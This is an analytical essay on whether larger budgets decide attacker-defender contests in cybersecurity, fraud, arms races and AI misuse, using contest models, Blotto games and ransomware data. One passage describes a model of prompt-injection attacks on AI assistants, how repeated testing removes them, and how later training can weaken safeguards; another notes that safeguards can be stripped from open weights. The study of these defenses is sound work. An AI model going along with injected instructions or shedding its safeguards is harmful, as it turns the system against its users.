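# Does the side that spends more win? Budgets and outcomes in cybersecurity, spam, fraud, arms races and AI misuse

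## The claim that the better-funded side wins

Attackers and defenders compete through technology in many fields. Spammers try to get past email filters, thieves try to use stolen cards before banks block them, hackers look for ways into company networks, and states build missiles against other states that build interceptors. Both sides spend money and respond to each other's improvements. A common view is that the side with more resources eventually wins, because it can pay for more engineers, machines and research. Economists have examined this view with mathematical models, political scientists with statistics of wars, and security researchers with measurements of breaches and criminal income. Recently, people have also applied it to AI, arguing that if the richer side wins, and society's defenders are richer than its criminals, then it may be safe to give everyone very capable AI.

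### Zuckerberg's version, 2024 and 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stated the claim plainly in July 2024. Meta had just released its newest Llama models as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead sold access to their models, which, as TIME explained at the time, let them monitor users and bar malicious ones. Responding to the worry about deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg wrote that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more compute (computing power) "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". If both sides run equally good models, the main remaining difference is how much computing each can pay for, and most criminals can pay for less.

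His position shifted a little over the next two years. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 he accepted that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. On August 10, 2026, he restated the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto about superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human capacity. He wrote that people in a free society own tools that can do harm, but the police and the army have more weapons and better intelligence. He argued that defenders will likewise have more compute for AI, and so will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models".

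So far this repeats the 2024 version. But in the new version defenders will sometimes have better models too, and Zuckerberg wants them to have a head start. He proposes that AI companies give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers who can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. This would give defenders more time rather than more money. The claim is also now closer to a rule than a forecast. Zuckerberg writes that society ensures that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". If poorly funded defenders lose, that shows the rule wasn't followed and doesn't count as evidence against it.

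The manifesto also makes a second argument, which does not depend on budgets. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, systems would become safer than they are today, because the same AI would find and repair their weaknesses, and in the long run most of the world's code would be verifiably secure. On this argument, defenders win whatever the attackers spend, because they run out of weaknesses to fix. His evidence is that widely used open-source software has proved more secure, since more people look for its flaws. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that this experience concerns accidental bugs, while security experts worry about deliberate misuse, and that anyone who has a model's files can remove its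 safeguards.

In a passage that is hard to reconcile with the rest, Zuckerberg warns that an AI system that improves itself might get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt, and so outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. That passage is about losing control of AI, not about criminals, but if efficiency can differ that much, a larger compute budget does not guarantee that a side will be stronger.

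Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, made the best-known objection in 2024. He told TIME that an attacker needs to get lucky only once while a defender has to be lucky every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment can take years to deploy. If a defender stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. How much this matters depends on how much harm one success does. Stopping 99 percent of attempts is a good result for a bank facing payment fraud but not for a country facing engineered pandemics.

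Casey Newton pressed the same point against the newer text in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He wrote that Zuckerberg never explains what to do about "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. The criticism is strongest against Zuckerberg's statement that society should adjust its strategy if harmful biological examples begin to emerge, because that plan assumes the first example is survivable. Newton is less fair to the rest of the biology passage, which asks for more humility and for measures that would work in advance: controls on the physical production of dangerous materials, and faster approval of new treatments. Wroe takes this extra caution as an admission that the whole strategy is unreliable, since the most dangerous use needs an exemption. That does not quite follow, because a software company can send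 a repair to millions of machines in a day and nobody can do the same with a vaccine. A person could consistently trust the larger budget in one field and doubt it in the other.

It is also unclear how far Meta will supply the equal models that the 2024 version assumed. The manifesto promised that some open releases would resume soon. In October 2026 Meta announced Muse Wonder, which it ranks with ChatGPT and Claude. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights.

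### What counts as spending

Much of the evidence comes from computer security, so a few of its terms need defining. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what the system's owner does not want. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software update that fixes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about but the software's maker does not, so no patch exists yet.

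When Zuckerberg compares the compute of governments with that of criminals, he is comparing aggregate spending, which is everything one side spends on a contest across all targets, actors and years. An attacker seldom faces all of that spending at once. Suppose that defenders spend $100 million a year to protect 10,000 systems, or $10,000 on each, and that a gang has $1 million. The defenders outspend the gang a hundred to one overall, but if the gang puts its whole budget into one system, it outspends the defense of that system a hundred to one. The result changes if the defenders can buy a shared defense, which they pay for once to protect many targets. A $1 million patch that closes the same hole in all 10,000 systems costs $100 per system, but the gang faces the full $1 million defense at every one.

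It matters who holds the money and whether they spend it on defense. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, pointed out in 2024 that AI-powered attacks are a much greater threat to poorer countries with young institutions than to rich ones. American budgets do not protect a ministry in Pakistan unless somebody spends them there. Yank-Jacobs (2026) writes in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute. The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that such companies decide for themselves who gets to use it. Her concern is democratic control, but their choices also affect defense. Most of that compute runs ordinary products, and it adds to the defenders' resources only when its owners use it for defense.

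The cost of carrying out or stopping one attack is also separate from a side's total budget. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) gives an example from early 2021. The criminal gang CL0P obtained an exploit for a zero-day in Accellion's file-transfer software, reportedly for a few hundred thousand dollars. It used the exploit to steal data from more than a hundred organizations, then demanded money to keep the data private. Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, estimates that close to a quarter of them paid and that the gang probably earned tens of millions of dollars. The exploit therefore cost the gang at most a few thousand dollars per victim. The victims' combined security budgets were surely many times larger than the price of the exploit, but the flaw was in a product they had all bought, and none of them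 could have patched it.

The cost-exchange ratio, which military planners use for missiles and interceptors, is the cost of stopping an attack divided by the cost of launching it. The related offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given level of success. It determines how large a lead in spending a side needs. If an attacker needs only one cent for every dollar spent on defense to have an even chance of success, a defender who outspends the attacker fifty to one still loses more often than not. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars have debated the balance in cybersecurity for decades and appear to lean toward the view that offense has the advantage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that the net effect of AI on the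 balance is "not predetermined" and will vary from tool to tool.

### What counts as winning

A defender can win by stopping a single attack, such as an intrusion or a missile. It can also win by keeping the loss rate low, meaning losses from attacks as a share of the activity exposed to them, such as fraud per $100 spent on cards, or by making the other side give up. People who argue about whether defenders are winning often mean different things by it, and ransomware shows how much the results can differ depending on which meaning is used.

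Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, used reports from financial firms to count 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023, both records, and 1,476 incidents in 2024. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives 2025 figures from the blockchain research company Chainalysis. Only 28 percent of victims paid, the lowest share on record, and the company credits better incident response and pressure from regulators, among other things. Defenders did very well by that measure, but total payments hardly changed, at about $820 million against a first count of $813 million for 2024, because the median payment more than quadrupled to $59,565. Ransoms are also only part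 of the damage. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone cost the economy over $2.5 billion, about three times all the ransoms that Chainalysis had traced for the year.

The gangs did not give up either. They claimed 50 percent more attacks in 2025, though they have reason to exaggerate. The rise continued in 2026. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports that the security company Check Point counted a record number of victims that quarter, spread over more gangs than before, even as several large organizations refused major demands. Low costs help to explain why the gangs persist. The average price of ready-made access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record. If only one victim in a hundred paid the median ransom, the gang would receive an average of nearly $600 per victim, enough to cover the access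 but not its labor and tools. Some ransomware developers do not need ransoms at all, because they rent their programs to other criminals by subscription.

### Two traps in the statistics

The obvious test of the claim, checking whether the bigger spender won more often across many contests, is unreliable because of two features of the data.

Parties under threat spend more, which biases comparisons of budgets and outcomes. Suppose that a bank with no security would face a 40 percent chance of a serious breach each year, and that a large budget cuts this to 20 percent. A bakery that hackers rarely target spends nothing and faces a 5 percent chance. The bank is four times as likely to be breached as the bakery, although its spending halved its risk. The same bias can appear in one company's records over time, because a company tends to raise its security budget after a breach.

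The other problem is that contests with an obvious result seldom take place. Imagine ten pairs of rival states. In seven pairs, the gap in resources is so wide that the poorer state gives way without a fight. The other three pairs are close to equal and go to war, and the slightly richer side wins about half the time. Someone who looked only at the wars would conclude that money hardly matters, though it settled seven of the ten disputes. Records of cyberattacks have the same gap when hackers pass over well-protected companies. Zuckerberg's remark that chemical and biological attacks have been rare has this problem too. He suggests that the reason may be a lack of financial motive, and if so, the rarity of attacks is little evidence of how well defenders would cope with people who really tried.

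Both problems tend to hide an effect of spending, so the claim could still be true even if budgets and results are only weakly correlated. A strong correlation would not prove it, because rich organizations and states usually have other advantages too, such as better staff and allies.

The evidence begins with mathematical models of contests, which show what must be true for the larger budget to win. In laboratory contests, experimenters set the budgets themselves, which avoids both traps, but the stakes are small and the rules artificial. Records of wars and disputes between states, and then of company budgets and breaches, have real stakes but are subject to both traps. Next come the costs of attack and defense in weapons, from missiles to roadside bombs, followed by email spam, payment fraud and the trade in software flaws, where researchers have measured what criminals spend and earn.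 In tests of AI attackers and defenders, experimenters again set the budgets. The evidence ends with what AI developers spend and what misuse has occurred so far, on which Zuckerberg's own premises depend.

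## What contest models say about unequal budgets

Economists who study conflict start from a contest success function, a formula that turns the attacker's and the defender's spending into the attacker's expected success. The most common one is the ratio form. The economist Gordon Tullock used it to analyze lobbying, and Jack Hirshleifer later applied it to armed conflict. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the attacker wins with probability

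p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Dᵐ)

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in spending affects the odds of winning. When m is 0, spending has no effect and each side wins half the time. When m is very large, the side that spends slightly more almost always wins. If a defender outspends the attacker ten to one, the attacker's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10ᵐ), which is about 24 percent when m is 0.5, 9 percent when m is 1, and 1 percent when m is 2. To hold the attacker to 1 percent, the defender needs a lead of about ten to one when m is 2, 99 to one when m is 1, and 9,801 to one when m is 0.5. Predicting the result therefore requires some idea of m as well as knowing which side is richer.

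The formula above also treats a dollar of attack and a dollar of defense as equally effective. When they aren't, a weight on the attacker's spending corrects for the difference. In the earlier example, where one cent of attack offsets a dollar of defense, the weight is 100. With that weight and m at 1, a defender who outspends the attacker fifty to one loses two times in three.

Splitting a budget across many attempts can help or hurt the attacker, depending on m. Suppose that the defender pays once for a standing defense, the attacker spends a tenth as much on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After ten attempts the attacker has spent as much as the defender, and a single attempt with all that money would have had a 50 percent chance of success. With m at 1, the chance that at least one of the ten small attempts succeeds is about 61 percent. It rises to 94 percent with m at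 0.5 and falls to 9 percent with m at 2. Attackers who make many cheap attempts therefore do best where money is least decisive. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, since a defender who notices the first one can prepare for the rest.

### Dividing a budget among many targets

The ratio form describes one fight, but most defenders have many things to protect and must decide how much to spend on each. Mathematicians have studied that decision since 1921, when Émile Borel devised what became the Colonel Blotto game. Two commanders simultaneously divide their forces among several battlefields without knowing each other's plans. Whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it, and a commander's score is the share of battlefields won. *The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) shows how both should play when their budgets differ and there are three or more battlefields.

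Both sides allocate their money at random, because an opponent who guessed a predictable plan could beat it cheaply. If there are enough battlefields, the richer side puts something on every one of them. A poorer side with a tenth of the richer side's budget puts nothing on 90 percent of the battlefields and matches the richer side's average spending on the rest. It wins half of the ones it contests, or 5 percent of the total. In general, the poorer side's share of wins is half the ratio of its budget to the richer side's.

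This holds at ten to one only if there are at least 20 battlefields. With ten or fewer, the richer side can match the poorer side's whole budget on every battlefield, so the poorer side wins nothing. For most of the cases in between, Roberson's *Errata* (2010) gives the poorer side's share as 2/n − 2R/n², where n is the number of battlefields and R is the richer budget divided by the poorer one. At ten to one, the poorer side wins 1.7 percent of the battlefields when there are 11 and 4.4 percent when there are 15.

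The weaker side gains from having more battlefields. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) adds an opening stage in which either player can create new ones. Once the gap in resources passes a threshold, the weaker player creates them and the stronger player never does. A company that connects more devices and suppliers to its network creates new battlefields for its attackers, without the attackers having to spend anything.

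In this game, the larger force always wins a battlefield. If each battlefield follows the ratio form with m at 1, both sides do best by spreading their money evenly, and a side outspent ten to one wins 9 percent of the battlefields rather than 5. Two other features of the game matter more for security. Every dollar protects only one battlefield, so there are no shared defenses such as patches. The score also adds up the battlefields won, whereas a hacker may need only one way in. Kovenock and Roberson, in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, treat how battlefield results combine as one of the two things that determine how players behave. The next section covers contests over linked targets.

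In the original game, leftover money is worth nothing, so both sides spend everything. Real defenders can keep what they don't spend. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) allows this, and its formulas imply a limit on how much wealth can help, because beyond some point it isn't worthwhile for a defender to spend more. Suppose 50 systems are each worth $2 million to whichever side wins them, and the attacker has $2 million. The defender's best plan is to spend $10 million on average, and the attacker then wins 10 percent of the systems. A defender with $1 billion would do the same. It could win all 50 by matching the attacker's whole budget on each, but that would cost $100 million, which is all the systems are worth. The example assumes that both sides value the systems equally, though a hospital usually loses more from an attack than the criminal gains.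 A larger loss would justify a larger budget, but the limit would still exist.

### When both sides spend more

In the ratio form, doubling both budgets changes nothing, because the formula depends only on the ratio between them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe questioned this assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) and pointed out that a common definition of the offense-defense balance also makes it. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones wrote in 1995 that if a state must invest $3 million to defeat one that invests $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. That implies that $6 million is just enough to defeat $2 million, which need not be true. If a country doubles the length of a wall that covers half of its border, the defense becomes much more than twice as good, because no gap remains for the attacker to use.

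They proposed two measures that can vary with the level of spending. The ratio-for-success is the defender's spending divided by the smallest attacking budget that would achieve a given level of success, such as one stolen secret, so a higher number means that attacking is easier. Success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success at a given ratio between the two budgets. Growth favors offense if either measure rises as both sides spend more, and defense if it falls.

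Their main example for cybersecurity is the search for zero-days. Suppose that a program contains N flaws. Both sides search for them, and one unit of spending finds one flaw on average until none are left. If the defender finds a flaw, it is useless to the attacker. The number of zero-days that the attacker can expect is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws that the attacker finds. The rest is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

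| Defender's spending | Zero-days if the attacker spends the same | Zero-days if the attacker spends a tenth as much | Attacker's spending needed to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | no amount is enough |

When both sides spend little, they mostly find different flaws, so if both search more, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". When both spend a lot, the defender has found nearly every flaw, including nearly all the flaws the attacker finds, and has already dealt with them. At ten units the defender reaches saturation, meaning it has covered every flaw and further attack spending gains nothing. The level of spending can matter more than the ratio. A defender who spends 5 units and outspends the attacker ten to one faces an average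 of 0.25 zero-days, while a defender who spends 9.8 against an attacker who spends the same faces 0.2.

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, the defender does not know which, and only so many troops can be useful at one point. In the version they plotted, there are ten points, each has room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. If each side has 1 unit, the defender can put only a tenth of a unit at each point, so the attacker masses at one point and gets 0.8 units through. With 2 units on each side, 1.2 get through. With 5 units each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot break through with the one unit that fits there. Their historical example is the Allied landing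 in Normandy in 1944, when deception forced the German army to spread itself over many possible landing sites. They argue that with far larger forces on both sides, Germany might have held them all.

From the two cases they derived four conditions that together guarantee this pattern, in which extra spending on both sides helps offense at first and defense later:

- Full defensive coverage of any one way in stops attacks there almost entirely.
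- With enough money, the defender can fully cover every way in.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to find at least one way in that the defender has covered much less well.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

The second condition is harder to meet, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it holds for missiles fired at a warship. In the standard model they use, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting the missile it aims at. If that chance is 70 percent and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, 9 percent of the missiles get through on average, which is about one in a salvo of ten and nine in a salvo of a hundred. The ship is much worse off against the larger salvo, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. It could avoid this only by firing so many interceptors that they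 blocked every path, and they would get in each other's way long before that. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it more plausible that defensive drones, which can hover and attack several targets in turn, could block every path, but far from certain.

### What the zero-day result assumes

The zero-day model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and flaws do not become harder to find as they run out. The third matters least, because Garfinkel and Dafoe found that spending still helps offense at first and defense later even if each extra unit of effort finds fewer flaws than the one before.

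The defender does better when both sides' discoveries overlap. If both use the same tool and find the flaws in the same order, the attacker gets a zero-day only by searching further than the defender. Equal budgets then give the attacker none, however large they are, and the larger budget always wins. This is the best case for Zuckerberg's argument, because it is roughly what would happen if equally good AI models looked at the same code and noticed the same things. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected highly optimized tools to overlap more than human researchers do, and so judged the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. A small study of how often two AI models, or two runs of one model, find the same flaw would do much to settle whether the larger budget wins.

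New flaws work against the defender, who has to find them at least as fast as programmers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defense has a decisive advantage only if tools let defenders find a large majority of their flaws and find them faster than programmers add new ones. The later section on the cost of software flaws covers whether they run out in practice.

They also assume, without listing it, that a flaw drops out of the contest as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, someone has to repair the flaw and every user has to install the repair. Under the more careful condition in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies their result to organizations that lag behind in security, an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not both identified and fixed. If the defender fixes only 80 percent of the flaws it finds, then with ten flaws and ten units of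 spending on each side, the attacker is left with two usable flaws instead of none, and spending more on searching would not remove them.

The model also shows when an older argument against searching for flaws holds. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw that a defender has just fixed, so defensive searching barely reduces the attacker's supply. This is correct when spending is low relative to the number of flaws. If a program has a thousand flaws and the defender finds ten, the attacker loses only 1 percent of its discoveries. The argument fails if defenders can search hundreds of times more thoroughly. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools as equivalent to more spending by both sides, so in their model cheap automated searching should make matters worse before it makes them better. The model does not include time, so it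 cannot predict how long the bad period lasts.

### Two models from 2026

Garfinkel and Dafoe take both budgets as given. In practice each side decides how much to spend after considering what the other will do. Two models from 2026 include that decision, and both use a version of the ratio form.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a company and a hacker who both invest in AI. The hacker's investment strengthens attacks and also makes the company's existing defenses less effective, for example by helping the hacker evade a detector. This second effect is larger when the company has more defenses to undermine, so over some range, a company that invests more gives the hacker a reason to invest more too. The hacker may give up once the defense is strong enough.

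Bono then spreads the contest over many attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. His measure is how much one unit of the hacker's effort raises the risk of a breach, divided by how much one unit of the company's effort lowers it, starting from zero investment on both sides. Below 1, the company's effort counts for more. If the company has a fixed capacity to process warnings and must split it among N surfaces, the measure is

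R₀ = αN / (δs(1 + γ(N − 1)))

Here α is the strength of the hacker's AI, δs is the strength of the company's, and γ runs from 0, when a warning on one surface doesn't help on the others, to 1, when it helps equally on all of them. Suppose α is 1 and δs is 2. With no sharing of warnings, R₀ is 5 for ten surfaces and 50 for a hundred. With γ at 0.1, it is 2.6 for ten surfaces and 4.6 for a hundred. With full sharing, it is 0.5 for any number of surfaces.

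Bono's main result is that full sharing cancels the advantage a hacker gets from a large number of surfaces. This result concerns the value of the next unit of effort. The chance of at least one breach still rises with the number of surfaces, as it does with the number of attempts, so a large company is not necessarily as safe as a small one. The hacker's advantage also depends heavily on the assumption that capacity for processing warnings is fixed. If that capacity grew in proportion to the number of surfaces, N, R₀ would not rise with N even without sharing. Bono measures investment as an abstract intensity of AI use, not in dollars, and fits none of the parameters to data. The model therefore suggests that a company may gain more by connecting its defenses than by buying more of them, but it does not show how much more.

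*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attacks in which instructions trick an AI system, such as an assistant that reads documents and uses tools, into causing harm. It adds time to the saturation argument. If the list of attacks is fixed, each round of testing has at least a small chance of catching any attack still on it, and fixes work and stay in place, then testing will eventually remove every attack. With a 1 percent chance of catching each attack per round, about 1,150 rounds give 99 percent confidence that a thousand attacks are all gone, and a million attacks need only about 1,850. If the list keeps growing, as it does when a model accepts longer inputs, the defender will eventually stop each particular attack, but others may always still work. The condition that fixes stay in place is also hard to meet, because later training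 can weaken a model's safeguards.

In the second half of the paper, the defender chooses how fast it will search for flaws and how fast it will repair the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. The two sides then race to find a flaw, and the attacker wins with probability a/(a + d), where a and d are the attacker's and defender's search speeds. This is the ratio form with m = 1, so here the value of m is derived from a plausible model of a race rather than guessed.

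The attacker gives up entirely if the defender's search speed multiplied by its repair speed reaches a threshold. The threshold equals what each hour of access is worth to the attacker, times the productivity of its searching, divided by the cost of its effort. It doesn't depend on the attacker's total budget, so a rich criminal and a poor one would make the same decision, because both stop when an attack is no longer profitable. If AI made searching eight times cheaper, the threshold would be eight times higher. A government that attacks for political reasons may value access so highly that no affordable defense would deter it.

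Defenders can sometimes afford full deterrence when spending less would serve them better. In one of the paper's examples, a defender who adds nothing to its existing defenses has an expected loss of 4 units, while full deterrence would cost about 3.4. The cheapest choice is a partial improvement, mostly in repair speed, which costs about 1.4 and leaves an expected loss of 1.6, for a total of 3.0. The attacker still gets in a third of the time, so an observer who counted only break-ins would conclude that the defender was failing, even though its spending kept the total as low as possible.

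Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks. Their simulations closely matched their formulas, but the simulations drew their random times from the same model, so the match confirms only that the algebra is right. It does not show whether real attackers respond to a defender's investment this way. One reason to doubt that they do is that they can rarely see what a defender has bought before they try to get in.

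## Weakest links and shared defenses, in theory and in the laboratory

The contest models treat the defense as one player with one budget. In practice, many parties usually share the defense and each spends its own money, so their total spending matters only if their efforts add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguished three rules for combining efforts, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems, using a city wall as an illustration. Under the sum-of-efforts rule, the wall's strength depends on all the builders' work together. Under the weakest-link rule, the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch of the wall. Under the best-shot rule, there are several walls and only the highest counts.

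Suppose ten companies have connected networks. Nine spend $1 million a year on security and the tenth spends $50,000. Their effective defense is $9.05 million if their efforts add up (sum of efforts), $1 million if only the largest effort counts (best shot), and $50,000 if only the smallest counts (weakest link). Total spending measures their defense only in the first case.

The rule also determines who free-rides, relying on protection that others provide. Varian found that when efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and everyone else free-rides. The best-shot rule gives the same result. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can free-ride, because one party's high effort can't make up for another's low effort. But the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then sets the level for all, because the others gain nothing by doing more.

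Suppose a large firm and a small firm share a system that, if it works, is worth $100 to the large firm and $10 to the small one. It works with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, and each unit of effort costs $1. If x is the firms' total effort, the large firm buys 4.6 units, the small firm buys none, and the system works 99 percent of the time. If x is the lower of the two efforts, as in a weakest-link system, each firm buys 2.3 units and the system works 90 percent of the time. The firms spend $4.60 in total in both cases, but the system fails ten times as often under the weakest-link rule. The large firm would gain by paying for some of the small firm's defenses.

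Hirshleifer concluded that people underprovide a common good least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Varian's results agree for identical parties, who reach the ideal level of effort under the weakest-link rule regardless of their number. When parties differ, a sum-of-efforts system becomes more reliable as it grows, but a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because each newcomer may be the one for whom effort costs most. When efforts add up, fining the party that can prevent failures most cheaply is enough. In a weakest-link system, Varian recommends a standard of care that every party must meet.

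### The same budget, spread out or shared

With the ratio formula at m = 1, the attacker's chance of taking a site is p = a/(a + d). A defender has 100 sites and 10 units of money, and an attacker has 1 unit. If the defender protects the sites separately and equally, each gets 0.1 units. The attacker then spends its whole unit on one site and wins with probability 1/1.1, or 91 percent. If the defender instead spends its 10 units on one defense shared by all 100 sites, the attacker faces all 10 units at any site and wins with probability 1/11, or 9 percent. To get down to 9 percent with separate protection, the defender would need 10 units at every site, or 1,000 in all.

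Shared defenses rarely reach everyone. A software patch, for example, does not protect organizations that have yet to install it. If five of the 100 sites cannot use the shared defense, the defender does best to divide its budget into six equal parts, spending 1.67 units on the shared defense and 1.67 on each of the five sites. The attacker's chance of success then rises from 9 percent to 37.5 percent.

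A shared defense can also fail everywhere at once, as Accellion's software did for CL0P's victims. If breaking it opens all 100 sites, the attacker takes nine sites on average. An attacker facing separate defenses can match that average by dividing its single unit evenly, because 0.01 units against 0.1 also wins one time in eleven, and it would almost never come away with none. Against an attacker who spreads its budget, the shared defense therefore replaces nearly certain small losses with a small chance of losing every site, without reducing the average number lost. This is better for a network where any entrance leads everywhere and worse for a group of sites that could survive losing a few members but not all.

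### Holding every point

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. The ratio formula with m = 1 gives each side's chance of winning a front. The attacker does best to spend equally on every front, because the first small sum spent on a front raises its chance of winning there more than the same sum added to a large one. The defender should protect all n fronts equally if holding them is worth at least n − 1 times as much to it as a breakthrough is to the attacker. Otherwise it should sometimes spend nothing, and its expected gain is zero.

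A defender who values success five times as much as the attacker does can therefore cope with six fronts. With eleven, it should give up half the time. If a defender has too many fronts, say 100, and still fights, its best plan is to outspend the attacker 99 to one. It then has a 99 percent chance of holding any single front, but only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of holding all of them. Clark and Konrad found that enough fronts outweigh a built-in advantage for the defender at each one.

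Varian ends his paper with a simpler contest, in which the chance of failure depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to spend its maximum and the attacker keeps attacking. Wealth matters only as the limit on what each side can spend. As in Majumdar and Chavan's model, the outcome depends on whether attacking is profitable.

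### Waiting for the attacker to find the weak point

In Clark and Konrad's model the defender moves once, but most companies can repair a weakness after an attack, and that changes what they should buy in advance. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe an "iterated weakest link," in which attackers find the easiest way in, the defender closes it, and the attackers move on to the next easiest. For example, when British banks introduced PINs for card payments, fraud moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card.

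In their model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and can block any of them at a cost. The defender knows roughly which attacks are cheap but can be wrong about their order by cost. The attacker knows the real costs, uses the cheapest attack still open, and attacks only if it is profitable. Böhme and Moore gave the defender an asset worth $1 million that loses $25,000 in each successful attack. The expected cost was $15,000 for the cheapest attack and rose by $1,000 for each one after it. They varied the defender's uncertainty, shown here by the size of its typical error.

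| Defender's uncertainty | Defenses bought if it can buy only once | Defenses bought at the start if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack, buying once | Rounds with an attack, adding later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 100% | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 32.7% |

A defender who knows the order buys eleven defenses and never suffers an attack. With a little uncertainty, the defender does better to buy nine at first and add others as attacks reveal the need for them. This defender suffers more attacks than one who buys twelve at once, but earns a 52.8 percent return on its security spending instead of 31.2 percent. With a lot of uncertainty, a defender who can buy only once buys nothing, because it is too unsure where to spend. A company that starts with a small budget and suffers regular breaches may therefore be spending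 sensibly, which is one more reason to distrust breach counts as a measure of who is winning.

This reasoning holds only if the defender can afford the first loss, here 2.5 percent of the asset, so it does not apply to the engineered pandemics that Casey Newton had in mind. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses. While a company waits to learn from an attack, attackers may use its hijacked computers against others.

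### Several layers in turn

Weakest-link arguments apply when an attacker needs to get past only one defense, but many targets have several layers. An intruder who gets past a company's firewall may still need a password, permission to reach the valuable files, and a way to copy them without setting off an alarm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among the defender's advantages and "attackers only need one success" among the attacker's. Both are true. Within a single attempt, the attacker must pass every layer, so the best-shot rule applies and one layer that holds is enough to stop the attack. An attacker who can try many times, however, needs only one attempt to succeed.

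Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, put the two together. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and N attacks are independent of each other, the chance that at least one gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If a site has ten layers of defense that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that any of five attacks gets through is about one in a thousand. Keeping the chance that low against a million attacks, 200,000 times as many, takes about 25 layers, two and a half times as many. Layers would help even the thinly spread defender with 0.1 units per site. If it could split that money into ten independent layers at no extra cost, the attacker would have to divide its single unit among them too, and its chance of success at the site would fall from 91 percent to 39 percent.

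The arithmetic works only if the layers fail independently and the attacker learns nothing from its failures. Lohn notes that some targets, such as a web service that answers directly to the public, have few layers. He also considers an attacker that does learn, so that a defense beaten once stays beaten. That attacker doesn't have to beat every layer in the same attempt. It can expect about n(1 − p)/p failures before getting in, which for the 25 layers above is 33 instead of about 1.5 billion.

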